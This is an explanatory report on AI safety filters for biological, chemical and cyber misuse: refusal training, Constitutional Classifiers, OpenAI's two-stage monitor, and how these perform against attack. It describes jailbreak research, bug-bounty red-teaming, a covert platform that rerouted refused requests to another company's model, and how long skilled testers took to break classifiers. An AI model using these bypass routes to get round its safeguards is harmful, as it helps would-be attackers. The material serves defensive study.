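# Can safety filters on AI systems keep pace with capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity?

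## What safety filters do and what keeping pace would mean

"Safety filters" is an everyday term for two measures that AI developers use to stop people from causing serious harm with their models. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests, answers or the model's internal activity, and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Both are safeguards, the general term for technical measures against misuse.

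Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI aim their strictest filters at biological and chemical weapons and at cyberattacks. By 2026 their models could give expert help in these fields. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks with little human guidance. Whether filters can keep up with such models depends partly on how the filters work and partly on what "keeping up" means.

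### Dual-use capability

Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity are hard to filter because most of the dangerous capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to release the pathogen might ask identically worded questions about growing it.

The standard example from cybersecurity is the search for vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker can use to break in. Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with its models, but the same scan can be the first step of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also notes that attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders look for and patch.

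The text of a request often doesn't show whether its purpose is legitimate or malicious. For work such as penetration testing, where a security professional breaks into a client's systems to show that it can be done, Anthropic draws the line by who is doing the work and who authorised it. A request may not include this information, and a malicious user can lie about it. Users may also give a false answer in good faith because they don't know what their work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed that they were doing basic or defensive research.

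### The path of a single request

Suppose someone claiming to be a virologist sends a question to a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's computers and users reach over the internet.

Refusal training takes place before a model is put into use. The model first learns from a large body of text, some of which contains dangerous knowledge. The developer then trains it further on example conversations, some of which show a refusal as the right answer, and rewards it for the kinds of answer that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) identifies the main weakness of these methods, which is that they change the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability. The security specialist Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, adds that people can phrase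 a request in any number of ways, and that a model may respond differently to the same words on two occasions. Models therefore answer some requests they were trained to refuse, though how often varies from model to model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of tests using requests meant to get around the model's cyber restrictions.

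A classifier on the input, usually a smaller model, separately checks the virologist's question and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold set by the developer, the system blocks the request. Some developers then use a fallback, sending the blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic sends blocked biology questions from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology, and OpenAI lets users of GPT-5.6 Sol retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. A fallback lets a student with an innocent question still get an answer while giving a would-be attacker less help.

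Some requests look harmless but lead to harmful answers, so an output classifier checks what the model writes, and can do so while the model is still writing. Two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

The developer reviews the account later, sometimes by weeks. Automated systems look for patterns across many conversations that no single message would show, and investigators follow up on the worst of them. The developer can then ban the user or tighten the limits. For example, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, though that total covers violations of every kind, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve.

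In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic looked further because the application described civilian researchers working at a military institute, which was odd. Its investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned every account involved, but the operator was back within days. A ban therefore delays and inconveniences a determined user, but perhaps not by much.

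### Other safeguards around the filters

Safety filters are only part of what developers do. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, sorts current practice into five kinds of safeguard on three levels. At the model level, developers filter the training data so that the model never learns some dangerous material, and later shape its behaviour through methods such as refusal training. At the level of the deployed service, they monitor use through classifiers and account review, and control who may use which capabilities. GovAI places the fifth safeguard, evaluation before release, at the governance level because it informs the decision whether to release a model, and on what conditions.

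These practices depend on one another. Developers use evaluation to determine how strong the filters have to be. For example, once OpenAI had evidence that Astra might reach the highest danger level in its safety policy for cybersecurity, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the protections. Access control reduces how much depends on the classifier, because a verified security team can get capabilities that stay blocked for everyone else (known as trusted access). Access control also depends on monitoring. Anthropic requires data retention from members of its verification programme for security professionals so that it can watch for misuse.

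The usual argument for stacking safeguards is that a harmful request has to get past all of them. Stacking helps less if the safeguards tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of harmful requests. If their failures are unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand gets through. But if any disguise that gets past one layer also gets past the others, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore asks for safeguards with "uncorrelated failure modes". It is difficult for outsiders to judge whether real safeguards meet this standard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, evidence on how well they work in real use is limited, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

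### Jailbreaks, uplift and errors

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they work for one question or one kind of question. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain. The difference matters because serious harm usually takes many steps, and someone with a narrow jailbreak would need a new one whenever the old one stopped working.

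The severity of a jailbreak also depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available to them. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw just before the disclosure, when no other tool could, would have provided great uplift. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would provide none. Uplift can therefore fall without any change to the model, because other tools have improved.

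A filter can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). With a given classifier, a developer can reduce one type of error only by accepting more of the other. A lower threshold for blocking catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Developers who consider missed attacks worse than wrongly blocked requests therefore set the threshold low. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests it blocks in this way the safety margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

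### The base-rate problem

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. In an invented example, a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
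| 99,999,900 harmless requests | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

Fewer than one block in a thousand is correct. Better detection would hardly change this, since a classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests would still wrongly block 100,000 harmless ones. The false positive rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million for half the blocks to be correct. The hypothetical volume is realistic. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was serving more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025, and at that volume the same error rate gives about 2 million wrong blocks a day.

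A biology classifier makes most of its mistakes on requests about biology, so a 0.1% error rate burdens some users much more than it would if the mistakes were spread evenly. Of 100 million requests, 0.1% is 100,000 wrong blocks. If biologists and security staff sent one million of those requests and received all the wrong blocks, they would lose one request in ten. The filter would then mostly hinder people whose work protects against disease and intrusion.

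The five misses also matter because a person whose request fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be much higher or much lower. The possibility of repeated attempts is still a good reason to have account review, which can stop them early.

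### Four meanings of keeping pace

OpenAI writes that the current stage of AI development requires "safeguards that keep pace with capability". The phrase can mean at least four things, and a developer can achieve one without achieving another.

Keeping pace can mean that the time or money needed to break a safeguard rises as fast as the harm it prevents. This standard doesn't require an unbreakable filter, which matters because Rescorla sees an arms race between developers and jailbreakers and doubts that jailbreaking will become hard in the near future, if ever. Testers can count the hours or money that a break takes, but the harm prevented is harder to measure. Suppose that breaking a filter took ten hours last year and takes twenty now. That is progress if the model behind it is much the same, but the filter has fallen behind if the model has meanwhile gone from helping novices to helping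 experts. No one has a common unit for hours of attack and expected harm, so any verdict involves judgement.

Keeping pace can also mean that false positives stay tolerable as more requests become dangerous. The same request can become dangerous as models get better at answering it. Anthropic said its 2025 Claude models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so it mostly blocked material that might help novices recreate known weapons. It could no longer give that assurance for its 2026 models, and it restricted a wide range of dual-use research questions on the strongest of them. A virologist could get an answer in 2025 and be refused when asking the same question in 2026. Any developer can secure a model by blocking all of biology, and Anthropic came close to that when it launched Fable 5. What counts as tolerable is open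 to dispute, but a filter that works only by blocking the whole field has not kept pace in this sense.

In a wider sense, keeping pace means that every comparably capable model has protection, which no company can ensure alone. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the covert platform built a mechanism that sent the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, so a block at one company only moved the request elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum warns that one developer's safeguards may become obsolete once others train equally capable models without any. The problem is clearest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because users can leave out the developer's classifiers.

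In the last sense, keeping pace means that developers find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from its earlier rounds of testing to check that its defences still cover them, and has a team on call around the clock for new ones. Such routines are good at catching weaknesses that somebody has already reported, but do less about faults that nobody is looking for. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's own account of its risks. A gap of that length is a failure by this standard even if no attacker ever found it, because the company was relying on a protection that was partly missing.

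## 2022 to 2024: refusal training and the hope that smarter models would refuse better

From 2022 to 2024, AI developers already screened some requests and answers with separate filters, but much of their published work was on refusal training. Some people in the field also hoped that models would refuse more reliably as they became more capable. The models that researchers tested then, such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, were far weaker than those of 2026, and later findings made much of what people believed about their dangers outdated.

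### Three ways to teach a model to refuse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers to teach it to refuse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. Some asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to score helpful answers higher and harmful ones lower. They then trained the assistant to write answers that scored highly.

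The assistant learns what sort of answer people preferred in past conversations, not a rule, and has to generalise from those preferences. Its behaviour in chemistry and cybersecurity therefore depended a lot on which conversations people happened to have. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models. The researchers weren't sure that the workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge answers on those subjects. They also saw no attempts to get malicious code, although the models had learned partly from computer code.

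Anthropic's next method replaced human ratings of harm with written principles, partly because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. After one objectionable question, the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used about ten principles in plain English. They had a model answer a harmful request, criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it, and then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. These choices replaced human harm ratings in training the preference model, though people still rated helpfulness. Anthropic could now change its rules without collecting new harm ratings, but the assistant still had to infer the limits of those rules from examples and scores.

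In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* described a method for teaching a model the text of the company's safety policy. OpenAI used it on o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI gave a model the relevant part of the policy with each request and collected its reasoning and answers. It then filtered these examples, removed the policy text from the requests, and trained the model on the examples that remained. This taught the model to recall the policy and reason from it without being shown it. In a final stage of training, another model that could read the policy scored the answers, and OpenAI used the scores as rewards.

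A model trained this way still has to apply the policy to cases its training did not include. OpenAI reported that o1 did this well. o1 also struck a better balance between refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless questions than GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google. However, the jailbreaks in that comparison came from a published collection, while a real attacker can adapt to the model's replies.

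### Why capability looked like a defence

In 2022, some evidence supported the idea that smarter models would be harder to fool. If a model understands what a request is for, a change of wording should not mislead it. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, recalls in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that people thought slightly smarter models might understand the situation too well to give harmful answers. A later test found only a weak link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks.

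In the Constitutional AI work, Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of answers and found that larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest and harmless answer. Size also seemed to reduce the conflict between being helpful and being harmless. In the earlier study of human ratings, preference models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance when judging the other. Training on both kinds of rating solved much of this problem, and larger preference models handled both better.

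The most direct evidence came from the crowdworkers' attacks, which Ganguli and colleagues used to compare models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones gave less harmful answers under attack, while three other types of model showed no such trend. But the researchers measured harm with the same preference model they had trained these assistants to score well on. The crowdworkers' own ratings of how well their attacks had worked showed no clear trend with size, and other people who reviewed a sample of the attacks often disagreed about which had succeeded.

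Reasoning models gave people a second reason to hope that smarter models would refuse better. OpenAI (2024) wrote in the system card for o1, its report on the model's safety, that advanced reasoning offered new ways to make models safer and more robust, because a model could now think about the safety policy while handling a suspicious request.

### Two causes of failure

By then, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had already argued in detail, in *Jailbroken*, that capability alone would not be enough. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red teaming. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude none. The researchers then tried 28 jailbreaks, and for every request at least one worked on each model. On another 317 requests, at least one of the three best jailbreaks worked 96% of the time with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The study counted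 any answer that addressed the request, accurate or not, so it measured how often the models failed to refuse and not how much harm their answers could do.

Wei and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. One is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these goals can conflict. They agree on most requests, but a prompt can be written so that refusing would go against the first two goals. The model then sometimes complies despite its safety training.

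A larger model has the same problem because the conflict is built into the training objective. Wei and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method they describe as the basis for GPT-4's. Its objective included a penalty for moving too far from the original model and a term for continuing to predict ordinary text well, so even safety training balanced safety against preserving the model's earlier behavior. They suggest that fully solving the problem might require bringing human values into training from the start instead of adding them at the end.

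The other cause is that safety training covers fewer abilities than the model has. A model's initial training text is far larger and more varied than the examples used in safety training, and the model picks up many abilities from it that nobody planned. If a request depends on an ability that the safety training examples never covered, the model may understand the request and answer it without any of the caution it learned elsewhere.

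Greater capability can make this gap wider. Some of the more complex jailbreaks did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, because it could not process them. GPT-4 could process them and often complied. Some cruder jailbreaks worked better on the weaker model, so added capability also removed some weaknesses. Wei and colleagues expected the number of abilities that need protection to keep growing, and to grow faster because users can combine abilities.

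Training against known jailbreaks did not solve the problem either. Claude v1.3 refused every request in one popular family of jailbreaks, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. But it also refused a harmless request written in the same style, and other kinds of jailbreak still worked.

The researchers concluded from this that safeguards must be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity". A filter that runs on a weaker model may not recognise a dangerous request that the main model can understand. This is awkward for developers, who usually prefer small classifiers because every request has to pass through them. Bai and colleagues had accepted a similar condition in their more hopeful work on written principles, where they said AI supervision could scale if the supervisor became more capable in proportion to the system it supervised.

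Wei and colleagues had no access to the inner workings of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. They also claim only that scale alone would fail, which leaves open whether developers could succeed by widening safety training as fast as capabilities grow, or by building better safeguards around the model.

### What later tests found about size and reasoning

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of size by attacking open-weight models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on simple classification tasks. Without safety training, larger models were often, but not reliably, harder to fool. In judging film reviews, the smallest model in one family failed almost every time under attack, while one with 12 billion parameters failed less than 20% of the time. In detecting spam, a model more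 than 50 times the size of another was easier to fool.

Increasing model size helped more when the models were also trained against attacks. Larger models learned from fewer examples but used more computing power to reach the same robustness. If attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker still gained. That advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues thought it might eventually reverse. These results support Wei and colleagues' claim about scale alone, but they also suggest that safety training may be worth the effort on large models. Detecting spam is very different from judging a virology question, so the exact rates are a poor guide to refusals in biology.

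Resistance to attack is similarly uneven across sizes of preference models, which supply the scores in refusal training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of one such model and found the middle one generally the hardest to attack. Part of the earlier optimism may have come from the choice of test. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on older robustness tests closely tracked general capability, while some other tests measured something distinct from it. A developer who relied on the older tests could mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

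Longer reasoning looked more promising than larger models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI let o1 models think for longer before answering. When the rules were clear, as in arithmetic problems with a hidden attempt to change the answer, attacks often failed almost completely once the model had enough time. The benefit was unreliable for harmful requests, because attackers could phrase a request so that answering it did not clearly break the policy, and more thinking did not stop them.

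Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law. More time can make the judge more careful, but it can't fix an ambiguous law. Dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity often involve this kind of ambiguity, so longer reasoning can be expected to help least with them. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that longer reasoning also protected smaller open models when attackers couldn't see the reasoning, but made them less robust when attackers could.

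### Early evidence on danger

By 2023, researchers knew that refusal training was weak. This seemed tolerable because there was little evidence that the models could help an attacker much. Two studies published in January 2024 tested whether the models helped with biological weapons, and neither found a statistically significant uplift.

The research organisation RAND ran one of them. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, formed 12 teams of three researchers, who played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write a plan. Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. Because an attack needs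 both parts to work, the researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root instead of using the ordinary average. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would therefore get 3 rather than 5.

Plans made with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans made without one scored 3.52. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). But the 12 scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, and with so few teams the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. No plan reached 7, where the range RAND called satisfactory began. An extra team with jailbreaking experience got the highest score, 5.24, under a less thorough scoring process. Mouton and colleagues attributed that score to the team's reading of scientific papers, not its access to the model.

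The safeguards also affected the result, because one of the two models refused many detailed questions and its users went back to searching the internet. RAND therefore measured what the models added with their refusals in place, which may be less than they could have added without them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came closer to separating the two. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Biologists given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while students used the standard one. Everyone worked through five research tasks in a session of up to five hours, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

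| Group | GPT-4 version | Gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | Gain in completeness (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | No refusals | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Standard | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. The correction guards against chance findings, which become more likely as a study makes more comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that. The decision to correct matters because, as OpenAI pointed out, missing a real danger can be far worse than raising a false alarm. The larger gain among biologists might mean that refusals held the students back, or that experts made better use of the model, but it's impossible to tell which from this study.

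Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory, and neither covered chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated its conclusion because it had looked only at planning. A review co-written by Hooker, of the research group Cohere Labs, found that much of the research on AI and biological risk was speculative or used limited methods, though it too concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

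If that was right, a weak filter did little harm. The danger a model adds depends roughly on how many would-be attackers get past its safeguards and how much help they then receive. OpenAI found that detailed instructions for dangerous work could already be found with a quick search, so someone who broke GPT-4's refusals might gain little except time. But weak filters become much less tolerable as models improve. If the help grew tenfold, a filter would have to let through only a tenth as many attackers to keep the danger the same.

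The early studies could not show how soon that might happen. Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful for planning an attack. Two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025), argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Later uplift studies had to test much stronger systems than those of 2023.

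## 2025 to January 2026: separate classifiers for biological and chemical misuse

In early 2024 weak filters seemed tolerable, because neither RAND nor OpenAI had found that models gave significant help with biological weapons. By mid-2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could rule out such help from its newest model. Both companies added separate classifiers that could block a dangerous exchange even when the model's refusal training failed. These classifiers covered biological and chemical weapons, and classifiers for cyberattacks came later.

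### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The method starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what a classifier should block and what it should allow. The chemical weapons classifier should block help with acquiring, making or spreading the most tightly controlled chemicals, or with evading the checks on their sale. It should allow questions about common medicines, cooking, water treatment and school chemistry. It should also allow requests about fake identity cards and phishing scams, because it only has to recognise chemical weapons.

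Anthropic then generates training examples from the list. A model with no refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers to them. Anthropic creates more examples by translating and rephrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also uses a model to generate further attacks. To reduce false positives, Anthropic adds many harmless requests from contractors. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

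Two language models learn from this material, one as the input classifier and the other as the output classifier. After each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Checking an answer token by token makes training harder. A harmful answer can begin with a harmless paragraph, and one high estimate is enough to stop an answer for good. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the output classifier on its highest estimate so far:

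p(t) = max(s(1), s(2), …, s(t))

Here s(i) is the estimate after token i. Using this formula from the start made training unstable, because each answer then trained the classifier on only one token. So the researchers began with the separate estimates and gradually moved to the maximum.

An output classifier can also flag harmful content too late. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts the user would have seen harmful material before the answer stopped.

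### What the first tests found

Anthropic offered people rewards of up to $15,000 to try to break a prototype of its classifiers. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

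Participants sent in 113 reports over two months, and none contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic describes it as more than 3,000 hours.

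However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A classifier is much easier to make robust if it can block almost half of all traffic, but few customers would accept such a classifier.

One report did seem to answer all ten questions. Anthropic traced it to a programming error in the software around the output classifier, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the response.

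The software developer Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that gets answers to only some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because they were mainly concerned with novices, who need reliable help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker must complete every step of a long process. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that a jailbreak gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing is about 7%, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model.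 The researchers estimate that over 50 steps, the classifiers cut the chance of success about 100,000-fold.

The model leaves out a lot, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a real novice could ask again after a failed step. Willison's objection still applies to an expert stuck on one step, who might need only one good answer.

Anthropic's figures for practical use come from a later version, which the paid testers had not attacked. It covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of allowed content. Anthropic tested it on automatically generated jailbreak attempts, including kinds it had excluded from the training data. The model refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without.

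The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried. The 339 who succeeded on at least one question spent about 3,700 hours between them. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

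The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after a successful attack.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four successes took at least 33 hours of effort, with an average of 50. A skilled person could therefore break these classifiers in little more than a working week. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed scored lower on average than an unguarded model's answers. This gap may overstate how much jailbreaks degrade answers, because participants tended to move on as soon as an answer passed.

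### Classifiers become a condition of release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to stronger protections as its models become more dangerous. One set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), applies once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3.

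Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that dangerous, but it could no longer rule out that the model needed the stronger protections. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives three reasons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to these weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Tests also take longer to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold as it gets closer to it.

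Constitutional Classifiers were the main addition, and at first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added slower, more accurate classifiers that review conversations afterwards, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted organisations. Anthropic did not design these measures to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

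ASL-3 requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, not to stop every attack. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or about 36 to 73 days a year. Anthropic considered this acceptable partly because it expected attackers to need weeks or months of help. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against anyone who needed only a little help.

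This forecast depends on quick repairs. In one test, Anthropic had a model write variations on jailbreaks from the earlier half of its red-teaming data, then trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour, though deploying a new classifier could take days. The repair also raised the false positive rate from 17.9% to 21.5% on test sets of harmless questions, including one of graduate-level biology questions. Even before the repair, the classifier blocked more than one in six of these questions, which an average over all traffic would not show.

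Anthropic also tested whether a known jailbreak would help a novice. It gave 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that automatically applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both.

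The trial had only eight people per group and tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade answers as much. The result for the unguarded model may matter more. The two studies of January 2024 had found no significant uplift in planning, but this trial found some. That made the classifiers much more important than filters had been in 2024.

OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if the model could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company said in June that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach this level. In July it released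 ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user, and treated it as High.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent scored below the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. But on ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Outside experts thought the agent could reduce days of research to minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

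OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, so a series of small gains could take a model past it without any one gain looking decisive. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had not demonstrated dangerous uplift but acted because it could not rule it out. It later treated gpt-5-thinking as High too.

Before these decisions, the companies could argue that a model was too weak to be very dangerous, even if people broke its filters. Their case for releasing Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent depended on the filters working.

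### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with biological weapons and to give no detailed, practical help with risky dual-use work. It also added a two-stage monitor that checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

A fast classifier first decides whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model sorts it into one of three categories: help with weapons, high-risk dual-use help, or general scientific explanation. The category determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme, which would give vetted organisations detailed dual-use answers but still block help with weapons.

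The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content in a test meant to resemble real traffic. The reasoning model was tested on harder material, borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. It caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. In ordinary use, the share of wrong flags could be higher because dangerous requests are rarer, or lower because harmless ones are easier to recognise. OpenAI deliberately accepted more false positives to catch more of the dangerous content.

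### The second generation

A year after the first version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described its replacement. The paper reported that the old design was weak because it judged questions and answers separately, although some exchanges are harmful only when the two are read together.

Attacks that exploited this weakness also tended to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions right, but only 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. The researchers worried about this difference because it suggested that attackers could find other attacks that reduced the model's accuracy less.

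The new design has an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question as the model writes it. Testers tried to break the design using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found two such vulnerabilities in about 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in about 695,000 for the old design.

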